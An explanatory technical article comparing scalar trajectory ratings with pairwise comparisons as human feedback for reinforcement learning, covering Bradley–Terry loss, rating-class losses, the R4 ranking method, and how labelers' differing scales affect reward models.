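# Scalar trajectory ratings versus pairwise comparisons as human feedback for reinforcement learning

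## What is rated and what is compared

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward behavior that brings more reward. This works well when someone can write the reward as a formula, such as the score in a video game. For many tasks no one can, but a person can instead teach the agent by judging samples of its behavior. The person can score each sample by itself, which is called a rating, or pick the better of two, which is called a pairwise comparison.

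A simulated cheetah, a jointed body in a physics simulator, is learning to run to the right as fast as possible. A person can watch one clip, a second or two long, and rate it "good" or "bad", or watch two such clips and pick the better one. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people supervise the cheetah both ways, for half an hour each. It is hard to tell which half hour yields the better reward function, mostly because of what the person sees and what the answer leaves out.

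### From a label to a reward

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (for the cheetah, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action $a$ (how hard to drive each joint). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through in one run of the task. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and it usually reaches the labeler, the person who gives the judgments, as a video clip. A reward function $r$ gives a number to every pair of state and action. The return of a segment $\sigma$ with $k$ steps is the sum of those numbers:

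$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. White and colleagues discount in this way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, add up the rewards without discounting, which in effect assumes that the labeler does not care when in the clip something good happens.

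A rating puts one segment or trajectory into one of $n$ classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best). The classes can also have names. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses "bad", "neutral" and "good" when there are three. A pairwise comparison records which of two segments the labeler prefers. Many systems also let the labeler call the two equally good, which is recorded as a tie. Christiano and colleagues added a fourth option, "can't compare", and discarded those pairs. They kept the ties and counted each as half a preference for each segment.

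Both formats rely on the idealized assumption that the labeler's answers follow from a hidden reward function. For comparisons, this means that the labeler prefers whichever segment has the higher return under that function. For ratings, Kharyal and colleagues assume that any trajectory in a higher class has a higher return than any trajectory in a lower one. Real labelers make mistakes, so the methods allow for some noise. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that a learning algorithm fits to the labels so that its predicted returns agree with them. The two formats need different loss functions, but both produce a reward model that the agent can train on as if it were an ordinary reward.

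Christiano and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as three processes that run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a labeler.
3. The reward model updates to fit all the answers so far.

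Send single clips instead of pairs in the second step, and this is the loop that White and colleagues use for ratings.

The reward model saves human time. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to rate at every step. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, labelers judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest. However, labels need to be collected throughout training. When the same researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played very long rallies that repeated the same strokes.

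The second step also requires choosing what to label, and this choice matters more for comparisons than for ratings. Covering 1,000 segments takes 1,000 ratings, but those segments form 499,500 possible pairs. As *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out, labeling every comparison is infeasible, so someone has to decide which pairs to ask about. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

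### What each answer leaves out

Suppose both clips show the cheetah on its back, and in one of them it slides slightly to the right. The labeler picks that one but cannot add, in the words of White and colleagues, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" or say how much better A is. Allowing ties does not help, because two terrible runs and two excellent runs produce the same tie.

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward at every time step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the clip with the higher total stays the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore set the level by convention, normalizing the predicted rewards to average zero.

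White and colleagues argue that training on comparisons cannot show how close the agent has come to what the labeler wants. They are plainly right, and the person who has to decide when to stop training needs to know this. They also argue that an agent trained on comparisons may get stuck more easily in a local optimum, meaning a behavior that beats its near neighbors but is still far from the goal. This claim is less clear. If all runs last equally long, adding 10 to the reward at every step does not change which behavior earns the most, so the agent does not need to know the absolute level of reward to improve.

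Ratings have the opposite gap, because they don't order clips within the same class. If a labeler rates ten clips as good and ten as bad, the ratings imply an order for 100 pairs, since every good clip beats every bad one. They imply no order for the other 90 pairs, in which both clips have the same rating. Late in training, when most runs of the cheetah are good, nearly every pair has matching ratings, so the ratings give little guidance on how to run faster. White and colleagues concede that their method may therefore learn a less refined reward function than comparisons would. They suggest using ratings for fast early learning and comparisons for later refinement.

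More classes would narrow the gap, because a labeler who can choose between "good" and "very good" can separate some of those runs. But the labeler has to keep the meaning of each added class consistent, and White and colleagues found that results got worse again when the scale was too long.

### Four grounds for choosing

The better feedback format is the one that produces a better reward function for the same human effort. Four properties affect this, and they do not all favor the same format.

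The classic argument for comparisons is consistency, meaning how reliably labelers repeat their own answers when they see the same thing again and how much they agree with one another. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics. They reported this from their own experience and did not quantify it. Their separate test of scores against comparisons used a simulated labeler, a program that answers from a known reward function, so it could not show how people behave.

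In theory, a rating can convey more information per query than a pairwise comparison if its scale has more than two levels. A comparison without ties has two possible answers, so it can carry at most one bit, while a rating on a five-step scale can carry up to $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits. A rating of "good" or "bad" also carries at most one bit, and far less if the labeler calls almost everything bad.

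Scale drift occurs when the same rating means different things to two labelers, or to one labeler at different times. A labeler may rate a stumble "good" in the first five minutes but "bad" by the thirtieth, after seeing the cheetah do better. Comparisons avoid this problem because a labeler whose standards have risen applies the new standard to both clips and still prefers the same one. Kharyal and colleagues treat the shift as normal human behavior and let their rating classes merge or multiply during training to accommodate it. White and colleagues raise a related worry that tired or inattentive labelers will not rate consistently from start to finish.

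Ease of answering covers both the time a label takes and the effort of giving it. Ratings have an obvious advantage because the labeler watches one clip instead of two, and participants in the study by White and colleagues gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with about 9 comparisons. Yet Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier in some domains. The effort depends on the material. Two nearly identical clips are hard to compare, but easy to rate if both are clearly bad. A single clip of an unfamiliar task is hard to rate if the labeler doesn't know what good performance looks like.

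These properties also trade off within a single format. Going from two rating classes to eight raises the possible information per query but makes it harder for a rater to use the scale consistently.

### From single actions to short clips

Ratings came before comparisons, and the early ones judged single actions. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people train a Tetris program by scoring its moves as it made them. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, extended the method to tasks in which the actions come too fast to judge one by one. The labeler had two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Tetris ran at less than one action per second, so each key press could be matched to one placement of a piece. In the second task, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the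 top. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread each key press over the actions of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Knox and Stone's instructions for labelers without a computing background allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real session. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Other methods eventually reached far higher scores, but only after hundreds or thousands of games.

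A TAMER rating differs in meaning from a later "good" for a clip of the cheetah, because Knox and Stone assumed that the labeler already takes the long-term effects of a move into account. The agent therefore picks the action for which it predicts the most approval, without adding up future rewards. Their paper also contains an early description of scale drift. They thought it likely that labelers expect more for the same approval as the agent improves, though they had not tested this.

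Comparisons came a little later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns from comparisons, to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. One of those groups later developed *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), in which the agent demonstrates a whole trajectory, the labeler ranks it against the best one so far, and the agent refines its estimate of what the labeler values before trying again. The motivating case was a swarm of robots, for which an expert can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the right behavior but can still recognize an improvement. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems.

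Whole trajectories take a lot of effort to judge, however, and other researchers were already shortening them. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also 2012) asks an expert to compare pairs of short snippets that begin in the same state. In most of its tasks, snippets lasted ten time steps. The paper argues that short pairs are more intuitive and manageable for an expert, although the expert in its experiments was a program.

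Christiano and colleagues used short clips with real labelers on much harder tasks, with neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They also stopped requiring the two clips to start from the same state. This makes the method more practical but the labeler's question less clear, since one clip may show the cheetah at full speed and the other show it getting up. A labeler who rates single clips faces the same problem. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and labelers took three to five seconds on average to answer. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

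Comparing short clips instead of full runs saves labelers time. Christiano and colleagues found that labelers took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, but that for longer clips the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. If a full run lasts one minute, watching two runs one after the other takes two minutes and yields one answer. In that time, a labeler who takes three to five seconds per pair can compare 24 to 40 pairs of short clips. The reward model learns more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. A judgment of a whole run also doesn't show which part of the run led to it.

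Clips can also be too short. Single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. The researchers also suspected that short clips were confusing to judge in the Atari game Qbert, where the agent failed to beat the first level with human labels. They chose the shortest clip length at which answering time had begun to grow in proportion to length.

Ratings remained in some use during these years, but White and colleagues returned to them in a form that can be tested directly against pairwise comparisons. They kept the one-to-two-second clips and the learning loop of Christiano and colleagues and had labelers rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. Kharyal and colleagues have since proposed another way to learn from the same kind of rating. Some recent work uses both formats. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people score the agent in real time, and the method converts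 each person's scores into comparisons before fitting a reward model to them.

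## How ratings and comparisons are turned into a reward function

A reward model is a neural network that starts with random weights, so its first predictions are useless. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how much the predicted returns disagree with the labels. Every loss relies on an assumption about how people label, and methods differ mainly in that assumption.

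With both ratings and comparisons, the labeler judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for every step. A clip's predicted return is the sum of its steps' predicted rewards, so without discounting, a label that raises the return pushes every step's reward up equally. If a simulated cheetah stumbles in a clip that the labeler likes, the stumble gets as much credit as the good strides. The reward model learns to give stumbles lower rewards only over many labels, because stumbles appear more often in clips that people dislike and a network tends to give similar states similar rewards.

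### Comparisons

Christiano and colleagues fit comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the return that the reward model currently predicts for clip $\sigma$. The probability that the labeler prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

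The probability that the labeler prefers one clip over the other depends only on the gap between their predicted returns. Predicted returns of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the labeler prefers the clip with the higher return, and so do 102 and 101. A gap of 3 gives 0.95. The Elo system in chess similarly calculates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

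The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual answer. If the labeler picks the clip with the predicted return of 2, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeler picks the other clip, it is 1.31. Over all the comparisons, the loss is

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

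If the labeler preferred clip 1, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0; these values are swapped if the labeler preferred clip 2. A tie sets both to one half, and its loss is lowest when the two predicted returns are equal. Other models give ties their own probability. An expected answer changes the model less than an unexpected one. In the example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in predicted returns has magnitude 0.27 if the labeler prefers the clip the model favors and 0.73 if the labeler prefers the other clip.

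Each pairwise comparison gives only an order, but how consistently labelers choose determines the size of the reward difference. If people prefer fast clips to slow ones 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1 fits best, and if they do so 95% of the time, a gap of about 3 does. This works only if pairs are hard to judge because their values are close. If a serious flaw is hard to spot in a two-second clip, labelers will give split answers, and the model will assign it only a small penalty.

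A perfectly consistent labeler causes a different problem. If the labeler never prefers the slow clip, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' predicted rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Christiano and colleagues limit the rewards by penalizing large weights. They tune the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training comparisons. They also rescale the rewards to a constant standard deviation before the agent uses them.

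"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" makes a final adjustment for slips, such as pressing the wrong key. In the plain formula, the probability of a "wrong" answer shrinks toward zero as the gap in predicted reward grows, but people slip at about the same rate however obvious the pair is. The paper therefore assumes that the labeler answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. This limits the loss from any one answer to $-\log 0.05$, about 3, whereas a slip on a pair with a gap of 10 would otherwise add about 10.

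### Ratings as numbers

The simplest way to use a rating is to treat it as the clip's return. If the labeler gives clip $\sigma$ the rating $y$, the loss is the squared error

$$L = \sum \left(\hat R(\sigma) - y\right)^2$$

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss fixes the absolute level of the predicted returns, since a clip rated 2 should have a return of 2, but it also treats the steps of the scale as equal. Suppose a labeler rates lying on the back "bad" (0), crawling "neutral" (1) and running "good" (2). The fitted model will predict the same increase in return from lying to crawling as from crawling to running, although the labeler never said the two improvements were equal.

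The spacing between reward values can change what the agent learns to do, even when their order is right. Suppose the labeler values clips of the cheetah lying on its back at 0, crawling at 1 and running at 10, but the reward function scores them 0, 1 and 2. By the labeler's values, running half the time and lying on its back the other half averages 5 per clip, while crawling all the time averages 1. Under the reward function both average 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer running half the time over crawling.

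The scale's upper limit is also a problem, because a clip far better than anything the labeler has seen can still get only the highest rating. Squared error then penalizes a model that predicts a higher rating.

Christiano and colleagues tried using squared error to fit a reward function to each clip's true total reward, as reported by a simulated labeler, so unequal steps between ratings could not have been the problem. This still did much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, which they suspect was because the size of the rewards varied so much. Squared error gives the most weight to the largest numbers, whereas a comparison counts about the same whether the clips score 5 and 6 or 500 and 600, as long as the labeler gives the same answer.

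### Rating classes as ranges of return

White and colleagues treat each class as a range of returns rather than a fixed number. They set the boundaries of the ranges from the data, which might be ten clips of which a labeler has rated four "bad", three "neutral" and three "good".

1. Normalize the predicted returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The normalized return is $\tilde R(\sigma) = (\hat R(\sigma) - \min)/(\max - \min)$. Suppose that the ten clips, in order, come out at 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.5, 0.65, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.
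2. Set the class boundaries so that each range holds as many clips as the labeler put in that class. Four clips are "bad", so the first boundary falls halfway between the fourth and fifth returns, at 0.4. The next falls halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7. With the two ends, the boundaries $B_0$ to $B_3$ are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.
3. Compute the probability that the labeler would put a clip in each class $i$:

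$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma) - B_{j+1})}}$$

4. Take the negative logarithm of the probability of the class that the labeler actually chose, and add these up over all clips.

The product in the exponent is negative when the return lies between a class's two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them, so the class whose range contains the return always gets the highest probability. The parameter $k$ reflects how noisy the labels are and is high for a reliable labeler. With $k = 10$, the calculation for the clip with a return of 0.5 is as follows.

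| Rating class | Range | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 to 0.4 | −10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.5 | 0.28 |
| neutral | 0.4 to 0.7 | −10 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.2 | 0.56 |
| good | 0.7 to 1 | −10 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = −1.0 | 0.17 |

The loss for this clip is 0.59 if the labeler rated it neutral and 1.79 if the labeler rated it good. In the second case, the algorithm will raise the predicted return.

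Matching the counts in step 2 places the boundaries between classes, but the right clips may not yet be in each class. At first, the four clips with the lowest predicted returns may be ones the labeler rated highly. Training on the loss then changes the predictions, which moves clips across the boundaries and shifts the boundaries too. White and colleagues match the proportions because people differ in how freely they give high ratings, so a strict labeler's "bad" range holds more clips.

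The choice of $k$ strongly affects the predicted probabilities, and the values used in practice vary widely. At $k = 1$ the three probabilities in the example are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.31, so the rating is almost random under the model. At $k = 30$ they are 0.11, 0.87 and 0.02. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) recommends a value near 1 after tests with simulated ratings, though the best value varied with the task and the number of classes.

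White and colleagues write that a class is most probable when the return lies in the middle of its range, which is wrong for the lowest and highest classes. Multiplying out the exponent gives a term in the squared return that is the same for every class, so it cancels. The remaining terms make "good" more likely as the return rises, all the way to 1. In the example, the probability of "good" is 0.70 at a return of 0.85, the middle of its range, and 0.86 at a return of 1. The loss therefore pushes the returns of good clips toward 1 and those of bad clips toward 0, and only the classes in between are most probable at a return inside their range.

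Rose and colleagues replace the product in the exponent with the squared distance from the middle of the class, $-k(\tilde R(\sigma) - m_i)^2$, where $m_i$ is the midpoint. The two formulas give the same probabilities when all classes are equally wide; otherwise the original slightly favors wide classes. In the example, the probabilities become 0.24, 0.58 and 0.18. The most likely class now changes from "bad" to "neutral" at 0.375, halfway between the two midpoints, instead of at the boundary of 0.4. A clip with a return of 0.39 therefore lies in the "bad" range, but "neutral" has the highest probability.

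Setting boundaries by counting also goes wrong when one class dominates. Early in training almost every clip is bad, and the algorithm usually processes the labels in small batches, so some batches can contain only bad clips. The "bad" class then covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and normalizing the returns still assigns 1 to the least bad clip, where an excellent one belongs. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, found that this made the fitted reward functions predict the dominant class almost everywhere. They include every class in each batch and give rare classes more weight in the loss.

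They also replace the logarithm with the absolute error $\sum_i |\mu_\sigma(i) - Q_\sigma(i)|$, where $\mu_\sigma(i)$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. This error cannot exceed 2 for any clip, which limits the effect of a badly wrong label. In the example, a "good" label on a clip with a predicted return of 0.1 gives a loss of 5.8 with the logarithm and just under 2 with the absolute error. Luu and colleagues needed this limit because their labels came from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together and sometimes describes things that are not there. The absolute error serves the same purpose as the 10% of random answers in the Bradley–Terry loss, and it should also help when careless people give the labels.

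White and colleagues' loss penalizes distant mistakes more than near ones, because the probability of a class falls as the predicted return moves away from its range. In the example, the loss for a "good" clip is 1.8 if its predicted return is 0.5, in the "neutral" range, and 5.8 if it is 0.1, deep in the "bad" range. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the problem in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* when they object that this loss ignores the order of the classes and penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 1 no more than mistaking it for a 4.

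Their remedy is to bring squared error back as a second term. They first convert the rating $y$ into a target by adding it up over the steps of the clip, multiplying by a constant $\alpha$, adding 1 and taking the logarithm. With $\alpha = 0.5$, as in their experiments, and a clip of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. This does away with equal steps but puts another arbitrary spacing in their place, with the lowest step nearly five times as large as the next. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable, and they offer no evidence that people use rating scales in this way. The relative weight of the two terms is learned along with the reward model:

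$$L = \frac{1}{2\lambda_1^2} L_{\text{class}} + \log \lambda_1 + \frac{1}{2\lambda_2^2} L_{\text{square}} + \log \lambda_2$$

A large $\lambda$ reduces the weight of its term. Without the logarithms, the algorithm could make both terms vanish by increasing each $\lambda$ without limit.

Ratings can also guide the agent without passing through the reward function. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original reward loss and adds a term to the policy's training that is meant to drive the policy away from behavior resembling the clips in every class but the highest. The push is stronger for lower classes. Comparisons could not directly identify which behavior to avoid, because the loser of a comparison may be an excellent clip.

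### Ranking one run from each class

Kharyal and colleagues drop the boundaries altogether. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. At each training step it draws one run from every class, predicts the discounted return of each, and ranks the runs by those returns from 0 (lowest) to $n-1$ (highest). If the reward model is right, a run's rank equals its class, and the loss is the average squared difference between the two:

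$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\text{rank}(\tau_i) - \text{class}(\tau_i)\right)^2$$

In the paper's example, the three sampled runs belong to classes 1 (neutral), 2 (good) and 0 (bad), and their predicted returns give them ranks 0, 2 and 1. The good run is ranked correctly, but the neutral and bad runs are swapped, so the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3$.

A small change in a return usually leaves every rank unchanged, so ordinary ranks provide no useful gradient for adjusting a network's weights. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. In an example from Kharyal and colleagues, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5, compared with exact ranks of 1, 0 and 2. Less smoothing brings the soft ranks closer to the exact ones but leaves less gradient for training.

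Each draw is balanced by construction, so R4 avoids batches full of bad clips. In practice it makes 64 draws before each update. But a class with a single run contributes that run to all 64, and if the labeler pressed the wrong key for it, the mistake carries as much weight as a whole class of correct labels. This could realistically happen, since some participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues used a class only once.

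The loss does not push the model to give two good runs the same return, so it may value one above the other. The loss also does not determine the size of the gaps between values. With exact ranks, a reward function that assigns 0, 1 and 2 to lying, crawling and running has the same loss as one that assigns 0, 1 and 10, though the two led to different behavior in the earlier example. Which one the agent gets depends on the network and on a penalty that keeps its rewards small.

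#### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes their loss if and only if it ranks every run in a higher class above every run in a lower one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no noise, that the reward model can represent the labeler's true reward function, and that the soft ranks equal the exact ranks. They call the set of solutions complete because it includes every reward function that fits the ratings, and minimal because it includes no others.

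The last assumption can be relaxed. With three classes, the result still holds if no soft rank is off by 0.45 or more, and with ten classes the limit is about 0.31. (The soft ranks in their own illustration are off by 0.5 to 0.7, so they would not qualify, but the paper also shows that lighter smoothing gives exact ranks in most cases.)

They also prove that minimizing the loss of White and colleagues can exclude the true reward function. The proof keeps the class boundaries fixed and assumes that the loss for a run in a given class is lowest at the midpoint and the two ends of that class's range of returns. Suppose the true reward function gives every run in the class a return slightly above the midpoint. These runs are all in the correct range and in the correct order relative to the other classes, but moving their returns to the midpoint would still lower the loss. An algorithm that finds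 the minimum will therefore reject the true reward function.

The details of this proof are shaky, because it repeats the mistake about midpoints for the lowest and highest classes and does not account for White and colleagues recomputing the boundaries as the predictions change. But the conclusion still holds after both corrections, as an example with four runs shows. Suppose the true normalized returns are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the labeler rates the lower two bad and the upper two good. The boundary falls at 0.5, and with $k = 10$ the true reward function has a total loss of 0.11. A reward function that gives the runs 0, 0, 1 and 1 has the same boundary but a loss of only 0.03, so it fits the ratings better by erasing the real differences within each class.

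How much this matters depends on the assumption that ratings are noise-free. White and colleagues built their loss for labelers who make mistakes, and minimizing such a loss on perfect labels pushes the classes as far apart as possible. The true reward function does not minimize the Bradley–Terry loss either if every comparison agrees with it and there are no ties, because doubling all the rewards widens every gap and lowers the loss. Doubling is harmless because the same behavior still earns the most reward, but flattening the differences between good runs can hide the best one. Kharyal and colleagues have found a real defect, but the proof does not show how often it causes harm when people supply the ratings.

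The result for noisy ratings is weaker. If the same run could receive different ratings on different occasions, the R4 loss is lowest when the run's rank equals its average rating. The method then recovers the right order as long as better runs get higher ratings on average, even if single ratings are often wrong. As the paper acknowledges, the calculation ignores that a wrong rating also changes which class a run is drawn from. The result also doesn't help when the errors lean in one direction, as happens when labelers use the scale differently.

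### When labelers use the scale differently

Suppose two labelers watch the same three runs of the cheetah. One rates them 5, 4 and 3, and the other rates them 3, 2 and 1. They agree on the order of the runs and the gaps between them, but the first labeler scores each run two points higher.

Pooling the raw ratings does little harm to a squared-error fit if both labelers rated every run. The best predictions are then the averages 4, 3 and 2, which keep the runs in the right order. But the model can learn the wrong order if the labelers divide the runs between them. For example, if the generous labeler rates only the middle run and the strict one rates only the best, the middle run gets a 4 and the best run gets a 3.

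With R4, pooling causes contradictions even when both labelers rate everything. The middle run is now in both class 2 and class 4, so a single draw can contain it twice, and no reward function can rank it above itself. The pooled ratings also place the generous labeler's worst run, rated 3, above the strict labeler's middle run, rated 2, even though the middle run is better. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this by training a separate reward model for each participant. They had little choice, because participants chose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 classes. As a result, each reward model had only one person's 100 ratings to learn from.

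A common correction is to standardize each labeler's ratings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Both sets of ratings then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, which removes the disagreement.

Now suppose instead that the labelers share the same standards but saw different runs. One watched three good runs and rated them 5, 4 and 3, while the other watched three poor runs and rated them 3, 2 and 1. Standardizing produces the same numbers as before, so the best poor run gets the same score as the best good run. This erases the two-point difference in quality between the two sets, which was the most useful information in the data. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. If a labeler sees nearly identical runs and rates them 3, 3 and 4, the standardized gap between worst and best is 2.1, almost as large as the 2.4 for a labeler who gave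 1, 3 and 5.

In reinforcement learning, labelers normally see behavior of different quality because the agent improves during training. A labeler who works on Monday sees a simulated cheetah on its back, while one who works on Friday sees it run. A single labeler can see the same change over half an hour. Standardizing the ratings in each ten-minute block separately would remove drift in the labeler's standards, but it would also remove the agent's progress, so the best failed attempt in the first block would score about as high as the best run in the last.

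A more careful approach is to fit one reward function for everybody and give each labeler their own thresholds. For labeler $m$, the probability of a rating of at least $j$ is

$$P(y \ge j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma) - b_{m,j})}}$$

where $b_{m,j}$ is the return at which this labeler is equally likely to give less than $j$ or to give $j$ or more. Let the three runs have returns of 3, 2 and 1. The generous labeler moves from 3 to 4 at a return of 1.5 and from 4 to 5 at 2.5. The strict labeler has thresholds in the same two places but moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. One reward function now explains all six ratings, and the steps of the scale no longer have to be equal.

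Thresholds alone can't show whether labelers differ in their standards or in the quality of the runs they saw. Ratings of 5, 4 and 3 from one person and 3, 2 and 1 from another could come from either. Pooling the ratings assumes that the standards are equal, and standardizing them assumes that the runs are equally good on average. Personal thresholds allow for both differences, but the two can be separated only if the labelers have judged some of the same clips, or at least similar ones. Without any overlap, raising one labeler's thresholds and the returns of that labeler's runs together fits the ratings just as well. A labeler who uses ten classes also has nine thresholds, which is a lot to estimate from a hundred ratings.

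All of this assumes that each labeler's scale is at least stable. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) studies a harder case, using conference paper reviews as its example, in which each reviewer may distort the scale arbitrarily, even adversarially. Standardizing can't undo that, since it only corrects for a shift and a stretch. The paper describes the common response of discarding the scores and keeping each person's ranking. Both labelers of the cheetah then supply the same three comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry loss can use directly. However, a ranking within one person's clips still can't show that Friday's runs were better than Monday's, and a person who rated only one clip contributes no comparisons.

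Changing which clips people see helps all of these methods. If each labeler gets a random mixture of early and late runs, their averages should differ only because their standards do, and standardizing becomes fairly safe. Having everyone rate a few of the same clips reveals differences in standards more directly. If the generous labeler gives a shared clip a 3 and the strict one gives it a 1, the two-point difference must come from the labelers. Repeating an early clip late in the session reveals drift in a single person's standards and requires one extra rating.

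## What theory says about information, bias and error

Suppose a labeler sorts ten clips of the simulated cheetah into five rating classes, with two clips in each. Ten clips form 45 pairs, and only the five pairs that share a class remain unordered, so the ten ratings order the other 40. A full ranking by pairwise comparisons takes at least 22 answers, because ten clips have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, each answer can at best halve the number still possible, and $2^{21}$ is only about 2.1 million.

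A full ranking, however, contains more information than the ratings supply. Sorting the ten clips into only five classes of two takes at least 17 comparisons, so each of the ten ratings still replaces at least 1.7 comparisons. This is consistent with the upper limits of 2.32 bits for a five-class rating and one bit for a comparison without ties.

Noise lowers all of these figures. Suppose that the better clip is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that the labeler picks it with probability $p$. The answer then carries

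$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which clip is better. That is 0.53 bits if the labeler is right 90% of the time and only 0.16 bits at 73%. Ratings lose information too. If clips fall evenly into the five classes, and the rating lands one class too high 20% of the time and one class too low 20% of the time (except where the scale ends), a rating carries 1.2 bits instead of 2.32.

Ratings also carry less information when the labeler uses the scale unevenly. If 80% of clips on a five-class scale are rated "bad" and the other four classes get 5% each, even a noiseless rating carries only 1.1 bits. Comparisons don't have this problem, because the system can randomize which clip appears on the left, so the answers split evenly however bad the clips are. But if the labeler can't tell two bad clips apart, the answer is nearly random and carries almost no information.

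Noise also makes 40 ordered pairs less informative than 40 separate comparisons, because all 40 pairs come from the same ten judgments. If the labeler presses the wrong key and puts one of the two best clips in the lowest class, that clip drops below the six clips in the middle three classes, which reverses six pairs. The same mistake in a comparison reverses only one. A clip rated slightly too high also looks too good in every pair that includes it, and averaging over those pairs can't remove the shared error. Converting the ten ratings into 40 comparisons and treating them as independent therefore understates the uncertainty in the result.

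### Order, size and level

More labels reduce noise, but no number of comparisons can fix the absolute level of the clips' values. If a labeler compares Monday's clips only with one another, and Friday's likewise, the comparisons also leave unknown how Monday's clips rank against Friday's. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) therefore assumes that a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. A neural reward model depends a little less on such chains, because it tends to give similar clips similar values even if nobody has compared them.

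Pairwise comparisons show the size of a difference only through how often the answers vary, and turning those frequencies into sizes requires an assumption about the noise. If labelers agree 73% of the time on one pair and 99.9% of the time on another, the second difference is about seven times as large as the first under the Bradley–Terry model, but five times as large under the Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

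Large differences in value are especially hard to measure from comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-valued option wins about once in 1,100 comparisons when the gap is 7 and about once in 8,100 when it is 9, so telling the two gaps apart takes thousands of answers. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in the estimated values has no limit unless the values lie in a known range.

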